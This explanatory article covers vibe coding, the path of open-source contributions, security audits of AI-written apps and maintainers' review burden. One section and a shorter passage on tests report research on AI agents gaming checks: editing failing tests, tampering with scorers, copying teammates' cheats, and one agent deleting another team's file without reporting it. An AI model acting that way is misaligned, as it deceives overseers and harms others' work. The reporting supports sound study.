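# Vibe coding and why some open-source projects refuse contributions made with it

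## What is vibe coding, and how does outside code enter an open-source project?

Vibe coding is a way of making software in which a person tells an AI model what a program should do, runs the result, and asks for changes until the program works, without reading the code closely. The models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and source code and can write both. The term dates from February 2025, when it was a slightly comic name for a weekend pastime. Within a year people were applying it to almost any programming with AI help, and much of the argument about vibe coding is between people who mean different things by it.

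Part of that argument concerns open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on under a public licence. Open-source projects depend on strangers to send in improvements, and on a much smaller group, often unpaid, to read them and decide whether to accept them. Some projects now refuse code that an AI model wrote, and many others accept it on conditions. Their reasons are hard to understand without knowing what vibe coding involves and how a stranger's code gets into a project's official version.

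### Karpathy's loop

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, introduced the term "vibe coding" in a post on X. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, the first empirical study of the practice, put the post's length at 185 words and remarked that earlier programming philosophies had each come with a book.

Karpathy described a loop. He used a dictation program to speak his requests to the AI panel of a code editor called Cursor, so he hardly touched the keyboard. The model then changed the code. Such editors normally show changes as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added, so that the programmer can approve or reject each one. Karpathy had stopped reading the diffs and pressed "Accept All". He then ran the program. If it failed with an error message, he pasted the message back to the model without comment, which usually fixed the problem. If it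 didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. Then he made his next request.

The human only says what they want and gives an opinion on how the running program behaves. Karpathy acknowledged that the code grew beyond what he could readily understand, and that he would have had to read it for a while to catch up. He thought the method was good for "throwaway weekend projects", but people mostly dropped that qualification as the term spread. He was not recommending it for software that other people rely on, still less for changes to somebody else's project.

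### Where the line falls

Within weeks, Simon Willison, a software engineer who blogs about LLMs, was worried that the definition was slipping. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) proposed a test based on what the person does after the model has written the code. If you have reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain to someone else how it works, you have done ordinary software development, even though an LLM typed it. In his own serious work, his rule was not to commit any code he couldn't explain.

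A model can therefore write every line of a program without the program being vibe-coded. Willison had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments of his own and was delighted that people who had never taken a programming course could now build small tools. He urged caution when a program handles passwords or private data, when it uses services that charge by use, and when other people will run it.

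Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, drew nearly the same line more than a year later. *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 21 May 2026) defines it as building an application by prompting an LLM, trying the result and prompting for changes, without looking at any of the code. By then, many programmers had begun having models write all their code and doubted that they would ever write another line by hand, but they still reviewed the code and cared about its internal structure. Fowler calls this agentic programming. He regretted that so many people also call it vibe coding, because he thinks the two differ in how they feel to use and in their consequences. He would limit the use of vibe-coded software to its author, or to a close group who understand the risks.

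Fowler's definition depends on whether anyone looked at the code and Willison's on whether anyone understood it, so they disagree about a person who skims a diff without understanding it. Sarkar and Drosos found people in that position. They analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers talked through what they described as vibe coding. These programmers scanned the generated code rapidly, tried out the application, and sometimes edited by hand. Their trust grew gradually, after repeated checks. The sample was only five videos from early 2025, all by people who could already program and were performing for an audience, so it is weak evidence about beginners. But it suggests that pure Karpathy-style coding was rarer than the talk about it implied, at least among people skilled enough to work another way.

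### How the word spread

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) is the best review of current usage. It is a multivocal literature review, a systematic review that includes blogs, guides and videos alongside academic papers. It covers 266 sources up to 9 September 2026, of which 76 are peer-reviewed. Siddeeq and colleagues found that they needed two definitions. Under the minimum definition, a developer expresses intent mainly in natural language, and one or more LLMs write and revise the code as the developer steers with further natural language, regardless of how much of the code anybody reads. The stricter definition, taken from Karpathy, adds that line-by-line review shrinks or disappears and that the developer accepts or rejects the output mainly on how it behaves.

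Of the 239 sources that bear on the meaning of the term, 69% present vibe coding as prompt-based development, or turning natural language into code. A third present it as agentic or semi-autonomous development, and 24% as AI-assisted development generally. (One source can count under several headings.) The 69% needs some care, because someone who describes vibe coding as programming by prompt may still assume that nobody reads the result. The sources were also selected using the minimum definition, so prompting was bound to score high. Still, the figure shows that most writers now identify the practice by how a person asks for code, and put less emphasis on whether anyone reads it.

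The practices that the sources report are better evidence of drift. Of 157 sources on workflow, 69 describe automated tests and similar checks as a core part of vibe coding, which is more checking than Karpathy's post would suggest. One interview study in the review found that some developers equate vibe coding with handing everything to an agent, while others still include inspecting and editing code by hand.

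Popular explanations also define the term broadly. Gutowska's IBM article *What is agentic engineering?* (2026) describes vibe coding as the free-form practice of prompting AI tools for code instead of writing it manually, which fits most professional programming in 2026. Osmani's *Agentic Engineering* (2026) calls it a "suitcase term" that people stretch to cover anything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow under human oversight. Some writers have tried to give the careful end of that range its own name. Willison proposed one, only half seriously, in *Vibe engineering* (2025), but by February 2026 he conceded that "agentic engineering" was becoming the more popular term. Gutowska credits that phrase to Karpathy as well.

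In May 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production systems. For routine jobs, such as a web endpoint that returns the result of a database query, he says he knows the agent will get it right. He compares this to using another team's image-resizing service at a large company, where you read the source only when something breaks. The comparison makes him uneasy because a coding agent, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to lose. He also sees a risk that each success will make him a little more willing to trust the agent when it is wrong.

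So the strict sense no longer separates careful professionals from careless amateurs as cleanly as it did in 2025. It is still the useful one for understanding the dispute in open source, so from here on "vibe coding" means producing software by prompting an AI model and testing the result without reading or understanding the code. An "AI-assisted contribution" is one made with any kind of AI help, whether or not the sender read and understood the output.

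### One date filter, made three ways

Suppose an open-source app for tracking household expenses displays a long list of entries, and somebody wants to see only those between two dates.

With autocomplete, the developer opens the file that draws the list and starts typing a function, and the tool suggests how the line might end. Assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which dates from 2021, mostly began this way, according to Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*. The developer almost has to read each suggestion, because the next line must fit with it.

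A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and can finish a programming task by itself. At their most autonomous, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), such systems generate a complete proposed change from a description of the task. The developer writes a paragraph about what the filter should do, and the agent searches the project, edits the screen and the database query, adds two tests and runs them. Reading the diff, she notices that the code treats the closing date as midnight at the start of that day, so a search for March leaves out an expense from noon on 31 March. She asks for a correction, reads the new version, and could now explain the whole change to a colleague.

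In the vibe-coded version, somebody types "let me filter by date", picks 1 March to 31 March, and sees the list get shorter, so the filter seems to work. But the expenses from the 31st are missing, and nobody will know until someone looks for one.

The model wrote all of the code in both the agent's version and the vibe-coded one. If the agent had handled the last day correctly on its first attempt, the two versions might have been identical. The difference is in what a person knows about the code, which the file doesn't show.

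### How common coding agents are

Most professional developers now use agents, although surveys disagree about how often. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026, of whom 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, so an independent figure would be welcome, even though it reweighted its sample for familiarity with its own products. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use. In April 2026, 37% of its respondents, and 40% of the developers among them, used AI agents daily at work. That question covered agents for any kind of work and was asked slightly earlier in a fast-moving year. Stack Overflow's figure for daily use was 14% in 2025.

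Evidence from repositories is similar. A repository stores a project's files and the history of every change to them, and agents often leave traces there, such as configuration files or a credit as co-author. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports such traces in 72% to 76% of nearly 12,800 projects started after August 2025, against 26% to 33% of some 128,000 older projects. The sample leaves out very small and unnoticed projects, and many of the new ones are tools for AI agents, which probably pushes the share up. However, the paper also reports strong signs that the search missed some use.

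GitHub is the largest of the platforms where projects keep their code. Its yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), shows commits (saved changes) and pushes (uploads of those changes) at new highs. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, gives the year's total as 17.9 billion pushes, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Using the same data, EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of proposed changes that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September, when they numbered 110 million.

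These numbers cover all of GitHub, including companies' internal work and people's private projects, where the person who approves a change may well be the one who asked for it. Growth has also sped up in critical open-source projects, according to the website AI World, which expects agents to contribute a growing amount and share of the code. None of these figures measures how much of the code anyone read, so the share that was vibe coded is unknown.

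### The path of an outside change

Suppose the person with the date filter wants it added to the real app for everyone. She can't add it herself, because only the project's maintainers can accept or reject changes to its official repository. A maintainer may be the app's original author, a volunteer who took over, or occasionally an employee whose company depends on the software. Anyone else who submits a change is a contributor.

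Contributors usually start by opening an issue, a public note on the project's tracker that reports a bug or suggests a feature. Some projects require this because it lets the maintainers say that they don't want a change, or that someone else is already writing it, before the contributor starts work.

Next the contributor makes her own copy of the repository, called a fork, which she can change without affecting the original. She saves her work there as one or more commits. A commit is a set of changes with a short message, a date, and its author's name and email address, and it normally stays in the history permanently.

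Then she opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to take her commits into the official version. It presents the diff, a description of the change and a place for discussion. (Some older projects, the Linux kernel among them, take changes by email instead. The mechanics differ, but the stages are much the same.)

In projects that can afford them, automated checks run before anyone reviews the change. A server builds the app with the change and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether other parts of the code give the right answers. If the filter breaks the monthly total, a test may well fail within minutes. But tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for, so the filter that misses the last day of a month will pass if no test covers that day.

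Review is the slow part. A maintainer reads the diff, perhaps tries the change, and considers whether it is correct, whether it handles dates the way the rest of the app does or adds a second way, whether it will be slow for someone with ten years of expenses, and whether the maintainers will still want to look after the feature in five years. The maintainer writes comments, the contributor revises, and this may repeat several times over days or weeks. Many pull requests end at this stage because the maintainer declines them or one side stops replying.

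If all goes well, the maintainer merges the change and it reaches users in the next release. The project is then responsible for it. When a new version of the phone's operating system breaks the date picker, or a user complains about 31 March, the maintainers have to deal with it, and the person who wrote the filter may be long gone. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source communities at GitHub, uses the term "drive-by contributions" for one-off changes from people who don't return. She thinks they can be helpful. But someone other than the author will have to fix the code, so a maintainer who merges one takes on an open-ended commitment.

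### Licences and the sign-off

A change also has to be legally usable. The person who writes code normally owns the copyright in it, and others may copy it only with permission. An open-source licence grants everyone that permission in advance. Some licences, such as the MIT licence, let people do nearly anything with the code so long as they keep the copyright notice. Others have a copyleft condition, which requires anyone who distributes a derived work to share it under the same terms. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel.

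In most projects, contributors keep their copyright and offer their changes under the project's existing licence. An old project may contain code from thousands of owners, and it is safe to use only if each of them had the right to contribute what they sent. Maintainers can't tell whether a contributor wrote the date filter herself or copied it from her employer's private code or a website with incompatible terms. Many maintainers therefore ask her to confirm that she has the right to contribute it.

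The commonest short form of this promise is the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The Linux kernel's developers adopted it in 2004, while a company called SCO was suing IBM over Unix code that SCO alleged had found its way into Linux. The contributor certifies that one of the following is true:

- she wrote the change, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence;
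- she based it on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, carries a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets her submit her modified version;
- she received it from somebody else who had certified it in one of these ways, and she has passed it on unaltered.

She also accepts that the contribution is public and that the project will indefinitely keep a record of it, including her name and email address.

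To make the certification, she ends the commit message with a line that gives her name and address after the label "Signed-off-by:". Developers call this kind of labelled line a commit trailer, and Git, the program that most projects use to track changes, adds it if she types two extra characters. The line transfers no copyright, and nobody verifies it. It is useful because an identifiable person has stated, in a permanent public record, where the code came from, which is harder to state about code from a model. Some projects, especially those with a company or foundation behind them, instead ask for a longer contract called a contributor licence agreement. Many small projects ask for nothing and rely on the general understanding that contributions come under the project's licence.

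### What the sender's work used to tell a reviewer

No one along this path formally tests whether the contributor understands her own change. For a long time no one needed to, because the work itself was reasonable evidence. To write the date filter by hand, she had to get the app to build on her machine, find the right file among several hundred, and work out how the app stores dates. If she had managed that and her code matched the style of the code around it, she could probably answer a question about it. She had probably also spent longer writing the change than the maintainer would spend reading it, which was some evidence of how much she wanted it accepted.

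Cabunoc Mayes lists the signs that reviewers relied on: clean code, a quick response, and an ability to handle complexity. These used to mean that somebody had spent time understanding the codebase. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) calls the effort involved friction, and says it protected trust for many years as a natural but imperfect filter. "Imperfect" seems right, because people pasted half-understood snippets from the web into pull requests long before LLMs, and the same effort put off newcomers who would have made good contributors. Still, a reviewer who assumed that the author of a tidy change understood it would usually have been right, and could decide on that basis how hard to look.

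When code is generated, its tidiness no longer shows how much effort went into it. Willison noticed this when deciding whether to use strangers' software. A repository with a hundred commits, a good introduction and thorough tests used to convince him that its author had taken care. He can now produce one in half an hour, and he says he can't tell the difference by looking, even when the project is his own. Instead, he now asks whether anybody has used the software for a couple of weeks. A maintainer reviewing a pull request can rarely find that out. The date filter is neat and its tests pass, but it may have come from the developer who found the missing day and fixed it or from someone who never opened the file.

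## What goes wrong in code that nobody has read?

Someone would probably notice the fault in the date filter eventually, when they looked for an expense from 31 March. Many faults are harder to notice. An app can seem to work well for a year while strangers copy its users' records or the total in a monthly report is slightly too low. Running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs somebody tried, and that person usually wants it to work.

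### A record fetched by number

Say the expense app gains an online version, where people open an account and see their entries in a browser. When a user clicks on an entry, the browser sends a request to an address on the app's server, which programmers call an endpoint, and the server returns the details. A model might write that endpoint like this, in the Python language:

```python
@app.get("/expenses/<int:number>")
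@login_required
def show_expense(number):
    return jsonify(find_expense(number))
```

The first line links the code to addresses such as /expenses/1042. The second blocks anyone who hasn't logged in. The last two look up expense 1042 and return it. No line checks that the expense belongs to the person who requested it.

The owner tests the app. She opens an account, adds a dinner and a train ticket, clicks on each and sees the right details. She logs out and the page no longer loads, so the login works. She could keep testing for an hour without finding a problem, because the app's pages link only to her own expenses. But if she changed 1042 in the address bar to 1041, she would see a stranger's dentist bill, and a short script that counted up from 1 would collect every expense in the database.

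The repair is a small change to the last line, which should look for an expense with that number and that owner. The faulty and repaired endpoints return the same result for every request that the app's own pages send, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the fault. The test that an agent would most naturally write, which logs in, adds an expense and fetches it, doesn't reveal it either. To find the fault, somebody has to open a second account and try to reach the first one's data, or read the code and ask whose expense it returns. A beginner who reads the code may still miss the fault, because they may see the line about logging in and conclude that the model has taken care of security.

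Security engineers call this fault broken access control. It is among the commonest serious faults in vibe-coded apps, as the audits below show.

### Other faults that a demonstration hides

Some code fails only on input that no ordinary user would send. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that unpacks ordinary compressed archives correctly but lets a specially made one write files outside the importer's own folder. An archive stores a name for each file inside it, and a name can include two dots, which mean "go up one folder". Unless the importer checks the names, an attacker's archive can overwrite the program's own files. Testing the importer with ordinary archives will not reveal this flaw.

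Pasting error messages back to the model, as Karpathy does, can also lead it to remove the symptom and leave the cause. If the app crashes while calculating the monthly total because one expense has no amount, the quickest way to stop the crash is to count missing amounts as zero. But the amount may be missing because the app misreads commas when it imports bank statements. The totals would then be too low, and without the crash there would be no sign of the error.

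Duplicated logic causes problems later. An agent that doesn't find the project's existing function for calculating the end of a month may write a second one, and both give the right answer at first. When somebody later corrects one of them, the other stays as it was, and the app shows different totals for March on different screens.

Models also sometimes invent dependencies. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made components that a programmer installs by name from a public index, and a language model can produce a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails, and the agent sees the error and tries something else. But an attacker who notices a name that models tend to invent can register a package under it. The installation then succeeds and puts the attacker's code on the developer's machine, and the app may still run perfectly well. A person reading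 the diff would at least have a chance to question the unfamiliar package.

Automated tests catch some of this, but they protect less when the same agent writes the code and maintains the tests. If a change breaks the monthly total, the agent can make the test pass by fixing the change or by editing the test to accept the wrong total.

### How often agents leave the hole open

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable on tasks where a known weakness could arise. The completions were short snippets from a model that is now outdated. The October 2026 security benchmark by Wu and colleagues is a much better guide to current agents.

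Wu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba began with 150 real vulnerabilities. They took 115 from public records, and security experts adapted the other 35 from faults in their own companies' software. For each one, they removed the code that had contained the vulnerability and had an agent write it again from a description of what it should do. They made three versions of every task, in which the agent had to write a function or two, whole source files, or a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks in seven programming languages. An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, used a similar design with 186 tasks, all in Python.

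The task descriptions don't mention security, just as a vibe coder's prompt usually wouldn't. After the agent finishes, one hidden set of tests checks whether the software works, and another tries the original attack on the running program. A program that does nothing would also resist the attack, so the useful figure is the share of tasks that pass both sets.

Six agents produced working software for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often produced software that both worked and withstood the attack, doing so for 25.1% of the tasks, while the others did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. For every agent, about two thirds or more of the working software was open to attack.

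Agents that took more steps over a task didn't write safer code. Agents almost never got a task right when safety depended on a policy that the description left unstated, as in the expense endpoint, where nobody had said who may see what. An agent that avoided a vulnerability when it wrote one function often introduced it when it wrote the whole file. The best model was safe at all three sizes of task for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. An agent that recognised a risk should do so however much code it had to write, so some of the successes look like luck.

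The 25% safety rate may not apply to vibe-coded software in general. Wu and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose repair touched many lines in large projects, and every task involves code where a serious vulnerability is known to be possible. Most code that people write with agents carries no such known risk. The agents also had one attempt each and no human to ask them for a security review, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's users can do. Both companies have since released newer models. The benchmark does establish that, for good agents in the autumn of 2026, whether code worked was a poor guide to whether it was safe.

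### Apps that people had already put online

Benchmarks are artificial, so agents could do badly on them even if the apps people publish are mostly fine. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) checked published apps. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code, a coding agent, and Lovable, a service that builds whole apps from a description. They kept an app only if an agent had made its first commit and at least 90% of its commits and lines, which left 9,041 apps. Nearly all were web apps, and 984 of those had a live public version. The researchers picked 200 of the live apps at random.

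The researchers then had AI agents audit each app four times, using two agents and two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, and the researchers removed duplicates and faults that no AI had introduced, leaving 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and, where it could, tested it by sending a harmless probe to the live app. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 1,287, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. That is about six per app, and 91.0% of the apps had at least one. Roughly two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. Broken access control, injection (where a program runs an attacker's input as a command) and faulty logins were common.

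One of the audited apps, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control. Deng and colleagues also found an injection flaw in it that let an outsider take full control of its server. They describe an earlier, better-known weakness in sites generated by Lovable, which was documented in 2025 in a public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The sites' databases lacked adequate row-level security, a setting that decides which rows of a table each user may read, so attackers without an account could access arbitrary users' data. A site with this weakness looks normal to its owner, who sees her own data when she logs in.

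The audit by Deng and colleagues is the best evidence there is on vibe-coded software in use, but it had no comparison group of hand-written apps, so nobody can say how much of the 91% is due to AI. Small hobby websites had holes long before 2025. The study also selected apps by who wrote the code, not by whether anyone read it. A developer who had Claude Code write everything and then reviewed all of it would count as a vibe coder here. The high rate of holes suggests the sample included few such developers, but doesn't prove it.

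### Code that works but that a maintainer would turn down

Even if a change works and is secure, an open-source maintainer can reject it because it does the job clumsily, doesn't match how the rest of the project is written, or alters files it didn't need to change.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested how far this standard differs from passing the tests (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects, which counts a fix as correct if the tests pass. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents as if they were ordinary pull requests. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the reviewers which were which.

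The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, although their own projects had merged all of them, which suggests that luck plays a part in review. After METR adjusted for this, roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests were still not good enough to accept. Some didn't fix the bug, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written by the project's standards.

These results come from older agents, dating from mid-2024 to the autumn of 2025. Human contributors can normally answer a reviewer's comments, but each agent had only one attempt. METR thought that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The complaints also changed as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable repairs barely rose, but many that would once have failed the tests now worked and were only badly written.

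The current benchmark is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists the criteria: whether the code is correct, whether its tests are good, whether the change keeps to its purpose, and whether it follows the project's style and standards. A task scores zero if the code fails certain criteria, and otherwise its score is a weighted total.

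The second version came out on 27 October 2026 with larger tasks and stricter criteria. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the best model at launch was Claude Opus 5.5 with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, Grok 4.7 with 28.6% and Kimi K3 with 17.7%. In November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and gave its score as 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison. The strongest public models are therefore still some way from what these developers want, although a maintainer might merge more or less than 49.1% of Fable's changes, because an acceptable change can lose points on lesser criteria. A maintainer who receives a pull request also doesn't know whether it came from a model near the top of the list or from a much weaker, cheaper one.

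The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning the things a good engineer would infer without being told. In one kind of task, the prompt points out a bug in one part of the program, and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part. Fixing only the first satisfies the request. Vibe coding and weak models make each other worse here, because the model fixes only the bug the prompt describes and the person checks only that fix, so the second bug goes unnoticed.

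Slow damage to a codebase doesn't appear in benchmarks that grade one change at a time, so finding it requires following projects over months. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, summarise such a study of open-source repositories that adopted a coding agent. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in these repositories with the change over the same months in others that didn't adopt the tool, to cancel out trends affecting both groups. The adopters produced more code for a while, but their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic analysis tools, and this didn't fade. The accumulated complexity and warnings were associated with slower development later on.

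It is unclear how general this is. In *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) reviewed productivity studies with seemingly contradictory results, including field experiments in which developers with AI finished 26% more tasks a week and a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with it. They suspect that AI speeds up work on new code but helps much less, or even slows people down, in software that has been growing for years. If so, this matters a lot for open source, because its best-known projects are mostly old and large. But the reviewers say that no study in their collection was designed to test the idea, and the agents in most of these studies are now out of date.

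### Agents that cheat on the check

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a check on a task without properly doing the task, for example by editing a failing test until it passes. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal also count as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a store of built software that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting what it had done.

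How often AI agents cheat depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The scenarios go beyond programming, so these rates don't measure the share of pull requests with a doctored test.

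Rates like these also depend on what the agent understands the goal to be. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Vibe coders apply a very similar standard when they accept a change because it seems to run.

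More surprisingly, 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Of those that had seen a successful cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new one, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Vaid studied agents that shared a record of their submissions, which isn't quite the same as a source repository. But an agent that starts work on a project also reads what earlier agents left there, including any shortcuts that remain because nobody has read the code.

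Even security tests meant to be rigorous can be flawed. Wu and colleagues took many of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection that came with its own security tests. They found that some of these tests checked the text of the code instead of its behaviour, so a program could pass by including the right comments. They had experts rewrite the tests, then pasted the lines of the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that it still failed the new tests.

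### Who checks, and what checking means

The survey by Fawzy and colleagues is the most direct evidence on what vibe coders do with a model's output. They kept 162 of 181 responses, divided equally between people with no programming training, novices who had done some courses or small projects, and professionals. The three groups had much the same opinion of the code, in that they saw its strengths and knew it could be wrong.

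About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it. The non-developers were the only group in which anyone admitted to never checking, and they more often left all the coding to the AI. When something broke, less experienced people tended to prompt again where a professional might debug by hand, and they found the code harder to understand at that point.

People were describing their own habits, probably too favorably, and 54 in a group is not many. Even so, only 45% of the professionals who vibe code said they check every time.

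Fawzy and colleagues call the pattern a perception–action gap, because people often know about the risk without being able to act on it. They cite earlier research in which people without training often missed errors in generated code even when explicitly warned to look for them, and took the code running as a sign that it was correct. This makes warnings a weak remedy. If the owner of the expense app hears that AI code may be insecure, she may well spend another hour clicking through her own expenses, which is unlikely to reveal a security flaw.

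### Human code has holes too

Defenders of AI-written code reply that people write bad code too, and the studies above support them. Every task from Wu and colleagues began as a vulnerability that somebody had shipped in real software, so the original code would score zero on security. That score can't be compared with an agent's 25%, because the tasks were chosen from vulnerabilities that people had missed, but it does show that reading alone doesn't keep code safe. When Cognition prepared its tasks, its audits often found subtle errors in the changes that the projects had merged, and in 80% of the tasks its reference solution differs from the merged one. In one audit, an agent found a security hole in the published code, which the company reported to the maintainers.

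Models have also become good at finding vulnerabilities. The creator of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has praised AI analysis, when used by skilled people, for uncovering deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools missed. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, agents did nearly all the work, and the human reviewers at the end rejected only about 8% of what the agents passed to them. Auditing 200 apps took 128 hours of computing, or less than 40 minutes per app.

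If a decent audit takes 40 minutes of machine time, there is little excuse for publishing an app without one, and less reason to insist that a human read every line. But the owners of 91% of those apps had either not run an audit or not acted on the results. The tools help people who think to use them and can judge the results.

Some of the security flaws in AI-written code come from the model itself. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained a coding agent on a mixture of security tasks. The agent then wrote safer and generally better code, and it improved even on types of weakness it hadn't trained on. Deng and colleagues found that asking for production-ready software and using an agent set up for security reduced the number of vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them. Flaws of this kind should become rarer as models improve, so arguments against AI-written code that rest on them will become weaker.

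The rest comes from decisions that nobody knew were being made. In a household expenses app, one such decision is whether a wife's entries are visible to her husband, the lodger, or the accountant who needs them once a year. No model, however capable, can work out the answer from the prompt "show the details when I click on an expense", though a better one may guess sensibly or ask. If it guesses, the choice is in the last line of the endpoint, and the owner can find out about it by reading that line, having someone explain it to her, or trying to open the lodger's expenses from the accountant's login. If she does none of these, she has still set a policy on who can see what, without knowing what it is.

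## Why did cheap contributions become a burden for maintainers?

As long as the expenses app is hers alone, its owner deals with any problems caused by not having read its code. If she sends the date filter to a project that other people run, one of them has to read the diff, remember how the app stores dates and check that the filter handles 31 March correctly. This takes about as long as it did before language models, even though she may have generated the filter in five minutes.

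Security reports have the same imbalance. Daniel Stenberg, the creator and lead developer of curl, noted in his slides on open-source maintenance that anyone can ask an LLM to find a security problem to report "at almost zero cost". The maintainer then has to check whether the problem is real. Maintainers call the worst submissions "AI slop", meaning AI output they judge to be low-quality and submitted with little human checking.

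### When a review is worth the time

A maintainer who reviews a stranger's pull request spends time now in the hope of saving some later, because she doesn't have to write a change that she merges. If she counts only her own time, the review pays when:

*chance of merging × time saved by a merge > time spent on the review*

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewing a pull request takes a maintainer 30 minutes and a merged change saves her 120. She breaks even when the chance of merging is 30/120, or 25%. Reviewing twenty such pull requests takes her ten hours. If she merges five, she saves ten hours and breaks even. If she merges two, she saves only four hours, and she would have done better to ignore all twenty and write the two changes herself.

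Before LLMs, it was usually easy for a review to save maintainers more time than it took. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites an older study of 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects, which found that 84.73% were merged. That figure covers regular contributors as well as strangers. At that rate, if each merged pull request saved maintainers 120 minutes, reviews could average 100 minutes and still save time overall.

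Generated code can change all three numbers. Reviews may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If review time grew in proportion, the break-even point would rise only from 25% to 28%.

The time saved may shrink much further because maintainers have coding agents too. If a maintainer could have prompted for the date filter in ten minutes and reviewed the result in thirty, merging a stranger's generated version saves her only those forty minutes. Since reviewing the stranger's version also takes thirty minutes, it needs a 75% chance of merging to be worth reading. The stranger has contributed only the prompt. A feature nobody on the project wanted saves no time, however good the code is.

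The calculation leaves out the benefit to users, which is often the reason to accept a change, and the years of upkeep that follow. It also treats each pull request separately, though maintainers have traditionally hoped that newcomers would keep contributing. Someone whose first patch takes two hours of review comments may send thirty good ones later. But *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) points out that a popular project gets many one-off changes from people with whom a maintainer may not want a long-term relationship.

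The sender also has a break-even point, and it has fallen much further than the maintainer's has risen. Suppose having a change merged is worth five hours of work to her, for the satisfaction or for her CV. If the patch takes four hours to write by hand, she will bother only if she thinks its chance of being merged is above 80%. If an agent writes it and she spends five minutes, any chance above about 2% is enough. So a patch with a chance between 2% and 25% is worth her time to send but not worth the maintainer's time to read. Few patches in that range would have arrived when people wrote them by hand.

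### The pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature and actively maintained GitHub repositories for pull requests that somebody had marked as slop. Some maintainers add a term such as "slop" or "ai spam" to the title, and others attach a label. The search returned 1,959 matches. One researcher checked them and removed 173 false ones, such as those in projects where "slop" meant something else. Contributors had opened the remaining 1,786 between July 2024 and the end of July 2026. The researchers then read the discussions and noted who had closed each request and why.

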